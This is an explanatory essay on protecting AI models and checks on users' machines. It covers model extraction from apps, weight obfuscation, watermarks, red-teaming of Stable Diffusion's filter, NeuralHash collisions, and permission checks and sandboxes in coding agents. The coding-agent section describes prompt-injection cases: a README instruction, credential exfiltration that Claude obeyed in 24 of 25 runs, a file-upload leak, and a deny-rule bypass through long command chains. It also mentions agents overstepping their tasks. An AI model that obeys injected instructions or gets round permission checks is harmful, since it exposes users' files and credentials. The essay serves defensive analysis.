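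Sun and colleagues then tried to extract decrypted models from the memory of 82 apps that seemed to use encryption. They could get the relevant feature to run in only 29, since some apps required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region. They succeeded with 18 of the 29, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so a more skilled attacker would probably have done better. However, they chose the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models, so the rate may not hold for encrypted apps in general.

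Extra layers of encryption made little difference in the cases that Sun and colleagues describe. A loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package. Another app encrypted both its model and the code that ran it. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of features the model expected as input, on the theory that nobody could use the model without that list. All three apps had to decrypt what they had protected to work, and the researchers recovered the models from all of them.

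Apps that buy models from the same supplier share the risk that those models will be stolen. Eighteen models appeared in 347 apps, or 40% of the 866 that used encryption. One model for detecting live faces was in 81 apps, so a thief could take it from whichever was easiest to analyse.

A stolen model can save the thief a licence fee. The Chinese company Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked without an internet connection. Sun and colleagues estimated that developing a model would cost about $772,000. Of this, $725,000 was a year's salary for five engineers, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many people the work needs.

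The security risk may matter more. Of the 1,468 apps, 872 checked for live faces, and over 100 used models for banking or loans. Someone with a copy of such a model can practise fooling it in private as often as they like. If the model ran on a server, the company could notice thousands of failed attempts and block the account.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies and heard back from five. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not known what harm a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for better hardware. The fifth, which had encrypted its models, started looking for stronger protection.

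### Using a model without copying it

An attacker can sometimes use an on-device model without extracting its weights, by running it through the app's own code. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,511 of the most-installed Google Play apps with on-device models, as of September 2021. Its software located the part of each app that passes an input to the model and receives the answer, then supplied its own inputs. This worked for 1,250 apps, or 83%.

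The app itself checks the licence, decrypts the model and interprets the file, so the attacker doesn't have to understand any of these steps. In 821 of the apps, the developers used their own file formats, which would have hindered copying the model, but Ren and colleagues could still use the models in 88% of these apps. Their software could not handle apps with heavy protection against unpacking, so the 83% figure applies to popular apps with ordinary protection.

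Core ML, Apple's software for running models in apps, lets a developer encrypt a model while building the app. Apple stores the key on its server, and the phone downloads it when the user first opens the app. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, then handles the key and the decryption. A person who copies only the app's files therefore gets an encrypted model without the key.

The security consultant Dawid Pastuszak tested Apple's encryption of Core ML models in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (2026). Pastuszak could not recover the key because Apple had heavily obfuscated the code that requests and stores it, but could send inputs to the model through the running app and change its predictions. Pastuszak writes that this approach "allows us to use other people's encrypted CoreML models".

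Because Apple's encryption protected the weights in this test, Pastuszak could not move the model to another kind of device or retrain it for a different purpose. But anyone who can query a model without limit can still collect its answers for distillation or look for inputs that fool it, without the company seeing the queries. The encryption therefore helps most when a company's main worry is a competitor shipping the same model.

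### Disguised weights for language models

Copies of language models circulate as well. Someone uploaded a model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the title *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* and presented it as Google's model, taken from a test version of Chrome. Google regularly releases new versions of Gemini Nano, and Chrome downloads each one in full. Replacing a leaked key would disable the old one, but a leaked model runs without a server's approval, so the old copy keeps working after a new version is released.

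Researchers have tried to run language models on a device without revealing the weights to its owner. Many devices have a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from the owner, but it usually lacks the memory and speed to run a whole language model. Several schemes therefore give disguised weights to the fast, unprotected processor and use the protected part only to correct the results.

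For instance, the protected part might multiply each column of the weight table by a secret number. If a column contains 2 and 4 and the secret number is 3, the fast processor receives 6 and 12. For an input of 1 and 1, it computes 6 + 12 = 18. The protected part divides this by 3 to get the correct answer, 2 + 4 = 6. In symbols, the fast processor computes *XWD*, where *D* contains the secret numbers, and the protected part recovers (*XWD*)*D*⁻¹ = *XW*.

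This disguise takes little work to undo, but it reveals a lot. The second number in the column is still twice the first. Adding a different random number to every weight would hide that ratio. The fast processor would then compute *X*(*W* + *R*), and the protected part would have to subtract *XR*. But computing *XR* takes as much work as computing *XW*, so the protected part would save no work by using the fast processor. Designers of these schemes need a disguise that hides the weights well and still takes little work to remove.

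*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that several prominent schemes for disguising a model's weights could be defeated. The schemes all reordered columns of weights, rescaled them, altered a small number of weights, and added a pattern that took little computation to subtract. Companies often make a private model by further training a public one, so the two remain similar. The researchers compared the disguised weights with the public model and used a small amount of data for the task to build copies that performed nearly as well as the private originals.

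Zhou and colleagues then added two new operations to the disguise. Against this improved version, their attack produced copies that were on average no better than an attacker could make without seeing any weights. They tested only their existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and they say they don't claim that it is secure in general. Most of the earlier schemes had also looked secure against the attacks their designers tried. The tests covered only four fairly small models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights.

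Wang and colleagues avoid disguises by running the whole model inside the protected part. This made the average wait for the first word 5 to 28% longer than in an unprotected version.

### Watermarks in stolen models

A company that can't prevent its model from being copied can use a watermark to prove that a copy came from its app. The company changes the weights slightly so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer to marked inputs. For example, a model that recognises banknotes might identify any photo with a small square in one corner as a five-euro note. Ordinary users don't send such photos. If the company suspects that another app uses its model, it can send that app some marked photos and check the answers, without access to the weights.

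A few marked photos can provide strong evidence. Suppose the model chooses among ten kinds of banknote, and an unrelated model would identify a marked photo as the chosen kind only 1 time in 10. The probability that it would do so for at least eight of ten marked photos is about 1 in 2.7 million. This assumes that the square doesn't push unrelated models towards the same answer, which the owner can test on models known to be independent.

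Many app developers don't know how to add a watermark. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that the app store add one, with the developer's permission, before it publishes the app. Their software extracts the model, changes some weights and rebuilds the app. It worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, or 81%. Because it has to extract the model first, it depends on the same weak protection that a thief would exploit. When Huang and colleagues tried Sun and colleagues' extraction method on several apps with encrypted models, it failed on nearly half of the models, and they had to extend it.

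A watermark can still work after its design is published, because the only secret is which inputs produce the chosen answers. The app store keeps the list of those inputs on its own computers. A thief who knows the store watermarks its models can try to add a new watermark, but Huang and colleagues argue that the old one would still be detectable.

The thief can still use the model. The owner also has to find the copy and be able to send it questions, which is possible if the thief puts it in a public app but not if a company uses it internally. The owner then needs a court or an app store to act on the evidence.

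### The hidden concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a safety filter. Anyone could download the model, the filter and the code, but the developers didn't document how the filter worked and concealed what it looked for.

The filter used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained to give an image and a matching description similar embeddings. After Stable Diffusion generated an image, the filter compared the image's embedding *u* with 17 stored embeddings *v*, each of which represented a forbidden concept. It measured their similarity as

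cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept had its own threshold. If the threshold were 0.20 and an image scored 0.25, the user would see a black square instead of the image.

The code for Stable Diffusion's safety filter contained 17 embeddings but not the words behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered 15 of the 17 words exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. The embeddings concealed the words poorly because a filter of this kind is likely to use words from a limited set, and anyone can compute the embeddings of those words with CLIP and check for matches.

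All 17 concepts were sexual, and the researchers confirmed that the filter let violent and gory images through. Three further embeddings represented children, and the filter was stricter about sexual content when an image resembled one of them. Fairly simple changes to a request were often enough to get sexual images past the filter.

This secrecy mostly hurt people who wanted the filter to work. For example, a developer building a drawing app for schools might reasonably have assumed that Stable Diffusion's "safety filter" covered violence and not added another one. Someone who wanted to make violent images would have discovered on the first try that the filter didn't block them.

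Secrecy also made the filter's mistakes harder to explain. Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15, although none was sexually explicit. It blocked none when they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently gave pictures of Trump embeddings close to one of the forbidden concepts. A developer whose customers complained would have had no way to find out which concept was responsible.

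The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accepted this as a valid concern but thought the disadvantages were greater, and their examples support this view. A developer could publish a plain description such as "this filter covers nudity and sexual acts but not violence" without printing any explicit words. After publishing their paper, the researchers also learned that LAION, a group that produces training data, had a readable copy of the list in a public repository. Stable Diffusion's developers had not mentioned this copy when somebody asked them about the hidden concepts.

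Hiding the list could not have stopped a determined user, because the filter was a separate step in a program on the user's own machine. The user could delete it, just as they could delete the image app's count of 20. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is no more secure, since anyone who has downloadable weights can alter that behavior. This kind of filter can only help people who choose to keep it, and they need to know what it does.

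Apple encrypts the safety filters for its on-device AI features, but a decrypted copy has been published. The forum thread *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters* discusses this copy. A commenter on another forum, trebligdivad, noticed a group of terms about death in it, alongside rules for capitalising Apple's brand names.

### Apple's plan to match photos on the phone

In August 2021, Apple announced a filter that would check users' photos for known images of child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material, had received more than 21 million reports in 2020, 28% more than the year before.

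Companies usually use their servers to check for known child abuse images. A child-protection organisation compiles a list of the images' fingerprints, and the company compares every uploaded picture with the list. The fingerprints come from a perceptual hash, a function designed to give the same or a similar result after someone resizes a picture or saves it in another format, whereas the result of a cryptographic hash would change completely.

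Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to turn a picture into 128 numbers. It then multiplied these by each of 96 fixed lists of numbers and recorded a 1 for each positive result and a 0 for each negative one, producing a 96-bit fingerprint. Apple planned to compute this fingerprint on the user's phone for every photo being uploaded to iCloud and compare it with an encrypted copy of the list.

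The privacy argument for this plan is that a company that compares pictures on its server has to be able to read all of them, including the millions that have nothing to do with abuse. A dishonest employee, a hacker, or a government with a warrant could then read them too. If the phone does the matching, the company can store the photos in a form it can't read and learn only about apparent matches. Apple added cryptography to keep itself from learning about other photos, and users could avoid the check by not storing photos in iCloud. Supporters of the general idea, called client-side scanning, said it would let the police investigate serious crimes while people kept end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

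Fourteen computer security researchers, including several pioneers of modern cryptography, rejected this argument in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They replied that encrypting a message does little for privacy if software has already searched it for the authorities. On a server, a company can search only what people upload, but software on a phone could search everything stored there, and only a policy decision would limit it to photos being uploaded to iCloud. Governments could then demand that it look for terrorist material or political dissent. Antivirus programs also search users' files, but to protect the user, whereas this software would work against the user.

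Abelson and colleagues give a precedent for such expansion. In 2009, China required Green Dam, a program for blocking pornography, on all new PCs. The program also searched for political keywords such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. A bug let any website a user visited take control of the PC. Apple's design was much more careful, and Apple is not the Chinese government. But careful engineering can't settle the objection, which is about what later laws might require Apple to do.

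### What people learned from NeuralHash

Abelson and colleagues also argue that scanning on the device is less effective because it lets adversaries study the system. A company that scans on its server can keep the algorithm private, watch for people who seem to be probing it, and stop answering them. It can also compare activity across millions of accounts. A scanner on a phone has to include at least part of the algorithm, and the phone's owner can test as many pictures against it as they like without anyone noticing.

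An early version of NeuralHash, Apple's image-fingerprinting algorithm, was already in iOS 14, the iPhone's operating system at the time. Outsiders reverse engineered it in barely two weeks, before Apple had launched any feature that used it. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had made harmless pictures with the same fingerprints as unrelated ones.

People also found at least two pairs of different pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million images, whose fingerprints matched by chance. That many images form about 10¹⁴ pairs, and NeuralHash has 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible fingerprints. If it had assigned fingerprints at random, the chance of even one match would have been about 1 in 800 trillion. But a perceptual hash must give similar pictures the same fingerprint, so it can't assign them at random, and some unrelated pictures will inevitably share one.

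Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how often they could deliberately produce false matches. They extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and used 20,580 photos of dogs in place of the real list. They altered 10,000 other pictures and made about 90% of them match the fingerprint of a dog photo. Many changes were hard to see, although some left visible patches of colour. The researchers warn that somebody could use such pictures to frame an innocent person or overwhelm Apple's reviewers with false alarms. They could also alter pictures to avoid a match, and they found that a fingerprint reveals something about the contents of its picture.

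After the first attacks, Apple said that its server would guard against false matches by checking apparent matches again with a second hash, which users would not have. A picture made to fool the phone would probably not match the second hash, so framing somebody would be harder than the 90% suggests. The second check is less useful against people who disguise real abuse images, because a disguised picture that got past the phone would never reach it.

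Keeping the scanner on a server doesn't completely prevent evasion. Abelson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers evaded perceptual hashes on servers with only a limited number of attempts. They also cite Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Creţu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, who studied scanning on devices and could hide 99.9% of their test images from detection with barely visible changes. Perceptual hashes are therefore weak wherever they run, but the weakness is easier to exploit on a phone because the attacker can confirm that an altered image escapes detection before using it.

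The list of fingerprints is harder for users to check than Stable Diffusion's list of concepts. Stable Diffusion's developers could have published what their filter covered, but nobody can publish a collection of abuse images for users to inspect. Even fingerprints can be sensitive. Abelson and colleagues report that those from PhotoDNA, an older Microsoft system, can be turned back into tiny grey pictures, sometimes clear enough to identify a person, though NeuralHash's shorter fingerprints seem much safer. Users would therefore have had to trust, without being able to check, that the list on their phones contained only fingerprints of abuse images.

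Abelson and colleagues praise Apple for publishing its design while it could still be changed, which let outsiders examine it, and for delaying the launch after they found these attacks. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

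## Permission checks in coding agents, where the user is the one protected

Most of the defences described so far protect a company from the people who use its software. A coding agent also needs checks that protect its users from the agent. Claude Code can delete files and run commands on a developer's laptop, so by default it asks for permission before doing most of these things. The developer could remove these checks but has little reason to.

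### Why these checks belong on the user's machine

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent decides to delete a folder called `old-photos`. The model provider's server could refuse to send that command, but it has only the information the client sends, which may not include whether the folder holds duplicates or the only copies. The server also has no control over the laptop once the command arrives. The client can inspect the folder, prompt the developer for approval and block the command.

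A developer who removes the deletion check exposes only their own files. But the check also has to withstand threats other than misuse by the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) names two: a model that does harm nobody asked for, and an outside attacker.

Attackers often use prompt injection, which means putting instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or a file, in the hope that the model obeys them. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the file's contents as text, and has no certain way to tell which parts are orders. The attacker doesn't control the user's machine and can't edit the client's checks, so they have to get the agent to do something the checks allow.

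### One harmless instruction, layer by layer

A developer downloads a project and asks Claude Code to run its tests. Somebody has added a sentence to the project's introductory README file telling AI agents to create an empty file called `hello.txt` in the user's home folder. The empty file would be harmless, but the developer didn't ask for it.

Claude may notice that the sentence has nothing to do with the tests and ignore it, but a persistent attacker will sometimes succeed. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

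Suppose Claude obeys and proposes `npm test && touch ~/hello.txt`, which runs the tests and then creates the file. Claude Code compares this command with the developer's rules. A deny rule blocks a command, an ask rule makes Claude Code request approval, and an allow rule lets the command run without approval. Claude Code checks them in that order, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. Ordinary program code applies the rules, and Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt don't change what that code permits. The developer has allowed `npm test`, but Claude Code splits the command at `&&` and requires permission for each part, and no rule allows the `touch` command.

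Claude Code also screens commands for text that could make its rules misclassify them. The developer alex000kim found 23 numbered checks in the leaked source, including one for invisible characters. Such characters might keep the rules from matching a forbidden command that the computer would still run. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user. The command in this example is plain, so it passes the screening.

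When the approval prompt appears next, a careful developer would wonder why the tests need a file in the home folder. But Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of prompts. Most of those commands were probably fine, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model judges actions in the user's place, and it catches about 83% of the cases in which Claude oversteps its task.

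The last layer is a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can change files only in the project folder and can contact only approved internet addresses. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code normally runs commands there without asking. The tests would run, and the operating system would then block the command from creating `hello.txt` outside the project folder. It would also stop one of the project's test scripts from creating the file. The rules would miss that attempt because they check the text of the command, not what a script does when it runs. For this reason, Anthropic says that a deny rule for a command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

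After the refusal, Claude may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox, so the developer still has to decide. But Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

### What the sandbox has to cover

The sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, so a misled agent could find private keys. The network limit stops it from sending them to anyone.

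Anthropic tested a similar risk in February 2026. One of its researchers tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so there was little to indicate an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would reliably stop such an attack.

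A sandbox can also leak data through an address it is supposed to allow. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox permitted the upload because the address was on its approved list. Anthropic added a check on the user's machine that passes only requests carrying that session's credential. Anthropic's servers couldn't perform this check because they couldn't distinguish the upload from any other customer's request.

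The hidden date marker also relied on information that only the client had, but resellers had a reason to remove it once they knew about it. Cowork's users want their files to stay private, so Anthropic could publish how the new check works without giving them a reason to disable it.

Claude Code's sandbox also has gaps. The developer has to turn it on, and if it can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. According to Anthropic, the sandbox doesn't cover Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow the permission rules instead. A developer can cover those tools too by running the whole program inside a sandbox.

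### The flaw in the deny rules

On April 2, 2026, two days after Claude Code's source became public by accident, Adversa AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported a flaw in the deny rules. Its report, *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, explains that Claude Code stopped checking these rules when a command chained together too many parts. It asked the user for approval instead, without mentioning that a rule forbade part of the command. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Claude write such a command.

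Anthropic's programmers had set the limit because analysing very long commands froze the interface. In a code comment, they reasoned that real users don't write commands that long and that asking the user was a safe default. This was reasonable for commands that people type, but a model can easily write a longer one.

The immediate problem was a frozen screen, and Adversa AI describes comparing a command with the deny rules as text matching that takes little compute, with no need for a model. Its own evidence therefore suggests a more ordinary cause than the one it blames, the cost of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). Adversa AI predicts that companies will skip more checks as token prices rise.

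The flaw removed one layer of protection but left others in place. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* reports that Claude refused some obviously malicious commands during Adversa AI's tests. A user at the keyboard could still refuse a request, and the sandbox would have applied if it was on. The danger was greater in automated runs, where, according to Adversa AI, the request could be approved with nobody watching.

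The leak helped people find the flaw. Adversa AI says that finding it took hours once the source was public, and IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) also attributes the discovery to the leaked code. The source also contained a newer parser that checked deny rules first, which Anthropic had not yet enabled in the public version. But people had found similar flaws without this leak. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25724* describes an earlier one, in which Claude Code could read a forbidden file through a link to it. Anthropic fixed that flaw in version 2.1.7, before the leaked version, 2.1.88.

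Anthropic fixed the new flaw within a day of the leak. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* cites the fix in the company's release notes for version 2.1.90, dated April 1. Adversa AI apparently didn't know about the fix when it published on April 2, since it told users what to do until one arrived. On April 4 it added that the new version had "seemingly fixed the issue". Customers who had updated were probably safe before the details came out. It is unclear whether Anthropic found the flaw itself or acted on a report.

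### Agents with public source code

OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are command-line agents much like Claude Code, but both companies publish the source. Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI -- Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026) lists the command-line program itself among the contents of the public repository, so alex000kim was wrong, at least about Google, to think the companies had released only toolkits.

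| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code of the client | Private, except the sandbox | Public | Public |
| Sandbox for commands | User turns it on | On by default | User turns it on |
| Network access in the sandbox | Approved addresses only | Off by default | Mostly allowed in the default Mac version |

The companies' agents also differ in what they do when an action needs approval and nobody is there to give it. Gemini CLI refuses the action, according to Google's *Policy engine*. This rule would have prevented the automated version of the problem that Adversa AI described.

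Publishing the source weakens these checks less than it would weaken the request token, because an attacker can install any of the three agents and practise getting past them on their own computer whether or not the source is public. The attacker still can't see a particular victim's rules.

How much an attacker gains from reading the code depends on the layer. Reading the sandbox's code doesn't let anyone make a command write outside the project folder unless the code has a bug. A list of screening checks is more useful to an attacker, because it shows which tricks the programmers thought of and the attacker can look for others. A model that reviews actions may be the most exposed. Codex has an optional reviewer model, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the reviewer's default policy is in the public repository. An attacker can therefore word an injected instruction to suit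 that policy. A business can replace part of the policy with its own text, which the attacker won't have read.

Users also gain from publication because they want the checks to work. In *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post about Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Anthropic similarly says it published its sandbox code "so the boundary is auditable". Agent Safehouse could examine Gemini CLI's protections without waiting for a leak. Any user might benefit from reporting a weakness in the deny rules, whereas no paying Claude user would benefit from reporting one in the request token. For this kind of check, the benefits of publication seem to outweigh the drawbacks as long as the company repairs flaws quickly.

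### When the employer writes the rules

Companies often want to set an agent's rules for all their developers. An employer might forbid Claude Code to push (upload) changes to the main copy of the company's software. An employee in a hurry may want to remove that rule, in which case keeping it on the client is no safer than keeping the image app's count there.

Anthropic lets business customers write such rules in an online console. Each copy of Claude Code downloads them when it starts and checks for updates every hour, and they take precedence over the employee's own settings. But Anthropic calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the employer doesn't manage, an employee can bypass them without administrator rights.

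Google's *Gemini CLI for the enterprise* describes settings files that apply to everyone who uses a machine. A copy of the document hosted by Mintlify warns that these files are meant to prevent accidental misuse and enforce company policy, and are not "a foolproof security boundary". They are still useful for those purposes because most employees don't want to bypass their employer's settings.

The rules can also fail to download. By default, Claude Code then uses a saved copy, or starts without the rules if it has never downloaded them. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that Codex applies rules from OpenAI's servers on a "best-effort basis" and continues without them if it has no valid copy and can't get one. An employer can set Claude Code not to start when the download fails, but a network fault could then stop every developer from using it.

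Device management is stronger because the employee no longer fully controls the client machine. The employer controls the laptop's operating system, which can prevent the employee from editing the rules file. Device management doesn't cover a personal laptop, and the employee may be able to run a different agent on the managed one.

Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* says that users can't override the rules an administrator sets in Google's console. That is presumably true of the official Gemini CLI program, but its source is public, so an employee could build a version that ignores any rules that Google's servers don't also enforce. Some of Google's controls clearly do run on a server, where altering the client doesn't affect them. For example, Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* explains that a company has to enable the service for Google's coding agent, Antigravity,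 in its cloud project before staff can reach it from there.

An employer can send all agent traffic through its own gateway server, which can identify the employee, record each request and refuse some of them. Anthropic offers a gateway that also delivers the employer's rules, and Claude Code normally won't start if it can't fetch them from there. To stop employees from bypassing the gateway with personal accounts, the employer can restrict which organisations' accounts work on its network. OpenAI (2026) ties its own staff's Codex logins to the company's workspace, limits which internet addresses Codex can reach, and logs prompts, approvals and results.

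A gateway can't fully replace the check on the laptop, because the commands run there. It could inspect the model's replies for forbidden commands, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code stalls if a gateway holds back a reply until it is complete. The employer in the example would do better to have the server that stores the company's software reject changes to the main copy from anyone without permission, whether an agent or a person sent them. The deny rule on the laptop would then only save the agent a failed attempt.

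## Hardware attestation on phones and servers

In hardware attestation, a chip in the user's machine holds a secret key that the user can't read. The chip signs messages without releasing the key, so someone who takes the whole app apart won't find it. This is the strongest reply to the claim that a company can't trust software on a user's machine.

Apple offers hardware attestation to app developers as App Attest, and Google offers it as Play Integrity. Related methods let a phone check which software a server is running, and let an AI company put its models on someone else's machines.

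### How App Attest checks an app

Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) gives the example of an app for supervised quizzes. A student reverse engineers the app and makes a copy that submits false answers, and the server has to tell the copy from the original. The genuine app begins by registering a key:

1. The app asks the phone for a new pair of keys. The Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone's chip, creates a private key *s* and a public key *p*, and keeps *s*.
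2. The company's server sends a challenge, which is a random value that it will accept only once.
3. The phone sends Apple information about the device. Apple checks it and returns a certificate that covers *p*, the challenge and the app's identity.
4. The company's server checks all three, confirms that the certificate comes from Apple, and stores *p* with the student's account.

When the student submits answers, the server sends a new challenge. The app combines it with the answers in a message *m*, and the chip signs the result:

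σ = Sign(*s*, *H*(*a* ‖ *H*(*m*)))

*H* is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *a* contains the app's identity and a count of the signatures this key has made. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server recomputes the hash, uses *p* to check σ, and confirms that the count has increased.

If the student changes an answer after the chip has signed it, the signature no longer matches. If they resend yesterday's message, it contains the wrong challenge. If they modify the app, they have to sign the new version before the phone will run it, and they don't have the company's signing credentials, so *a* contains the wrong identity. Claude Code's request token has no such protection, because the function that produces it runs entirely in software.

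As MITRE's advice on CWE-602 would suggest, Apple tells developers to check the certificate on the server and never in the app.

### Google's three device verdicts

With Play Integrity, Google assesses the phone and sends the company a verdict. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* lists verdicts on whether the user installed or paid for the app on Google Play, whether the app is unmodified, and whether the device is genuine. The device verdict has three levels. On phones running Android 13 or later, it has required evidence from the hardware since May 2025, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*.

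| Verdict | What the phone needs |
|---|---|
| Basic | A physical Android device with a hardware attestation key, even if the owner has replaced the operating system |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified operating system |
| Strong | The same, plus security updates from the past year |

The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system, and locking it keeps the owner from starting a different one. Google doesn't block anyone itself. A company might let someone whose phone has the device verdict sign up normally, and ask for further proof of identity if the phone has only the basic verdict.

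### Dishonest users with genuine phones

A valid signature is good evidence that a genuine copy of the app sent the request from a genuine device, but not that the user is honest. The student can take the quiz in the real app with a textbook open. A company that wants to distil a chatbot can buy 100 phones, run the real app on each and save the answers.

The evidence also depends on the phone's operating system, which tells the chip which app is asking for a signature. Apple says in its documentation that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system". Google also offers some developers obfuscation and checks inside the running app, so it evidently doesn't consider attestation enough.

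Apple also warns that a compromised device can act as a broker, obtaining valid attestations for modified apps on other devices. In *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, an Apple engineer confirmed the problem in reply to a developer, but added that a second device can't sign with the broker's key. The broker therefore has to take part in every signed request.

To help companies find brokers, Apple counts roughly how many keys each device has registered for an app in the past 30 days. A person who reinstalls the app twice might have three keys, while a broker might have hundreds. The company receives the count without learning which device it belongs to. Apple recommends treating a high count as a reason to investigate, not to ban automatically.

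### One phone's key and everyone's key

Hardware keys are harder to extract than software keys, and they also limit the damage when somebody succeeds. Suppose the image app with 20 free images a day has a million users. One design puts the same secret constant in every copy of the app. The other gives each phone its own hardware key, and the server counts images by key.

The shared constant has the same weakness as an API key inside an app. Once an attacker publishes it, the company can disable it only by updating all one million genuine copies.

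An attacker who extracts one phone's key gets 20 images a day. If 10,000 people share the key, they still get 20 images between them, and the server can detect the sudden rise in requests from that key. The company can then cancel the key, which inconveniences one customer. To get 200,000 images a day, the attacker would need 10,000 keys. Apple's count of the keys registered on each phone matters because one phone can register several.

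This advantage shrinks if a flaw in the chip lets attackers easily extract keys from every phone of the same model. Leaked keys are also a problem, because a company can't revoke a key if it doesn't know the key was stolen. The *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, written by Germany's interior ministry (BMI) for a digital identity wallet, describes a planned additional safeguard against Android attestation keys that have leaked without becoming public.

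### Servers that phones can check

So far the company has been checking the user's machine. A user who sends private messages to an AI model has the opposite problem of checking the company's server. The company may promise not to keep the messages, but the user normally can't see what the server does with them.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, to make such a promise checkable. It handles requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a phone decides whether to trust a server. Apple publishes a measurement of each version of the server's software, essentially a hash of the code, in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove any without detection. When a server starts, its chip measures the software and signs the result. The phone checks this measurement against the log and encrypts the user's request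 so that only servers running a logged version can read it.

If an Apple employee secretly added a line of code that saves every prompt, the server's measurement would change and phones would stop sending it requests. Apple could add the altered version to the log, but it has promised to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, so outside researchers could find the line. The altered server might collect prompts until the software was published, but the log entry would remain as evidence.

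Publishing the software strengthens this defence because a measurement helps the user only if someone can match it to software that people can read. The only secrets are the keys in the servers' chips, which is close to the open design that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

Apple also planned for attackers who can physically open a server. It photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine, fits a switch that detects tampering, and inspects the machine again at the data centre. The phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and an outside company's relay hides the phone's network address. An attacker who broke into one server could therefore read only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose.

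The security company Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), called the design "exceptional". Researchers can inspect the published software, but users have to trust Apple about the hardware because Apple makes the phone, designs the server's chip and issues the certificates.

### Model weights on somebody else's machine

A hospital might want to run an AI model in its own building so that patient records never leave. The model's developer might agree only if the hospital's staff can't copy the weights. Encrypting the weights isn't enough, as the encrypted models in phone apps showed.

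Confidential computing addresses this by running a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, inside a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory, so an administrator who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. Intel and AMD build this into server processors. Nvidia's first AI chip with the feature, the H100, shipped in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notes that companies have used trusted execution environments to train proprietary AI models.

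The developer sends the hospital the encrypted weights, *c* = Enc(*k*, *W*), but not the key *k*. The hospital's server starts the developer's software inside the protected environment, and the processor signs a report identifying that software. The developer's server checks the signature and the report, and sends *k* to the protected environment only if both are valid. If the hospital has altered the software to save a copy of *W*, the report doesn't match the developer's version, so the server doesn't send *k*.

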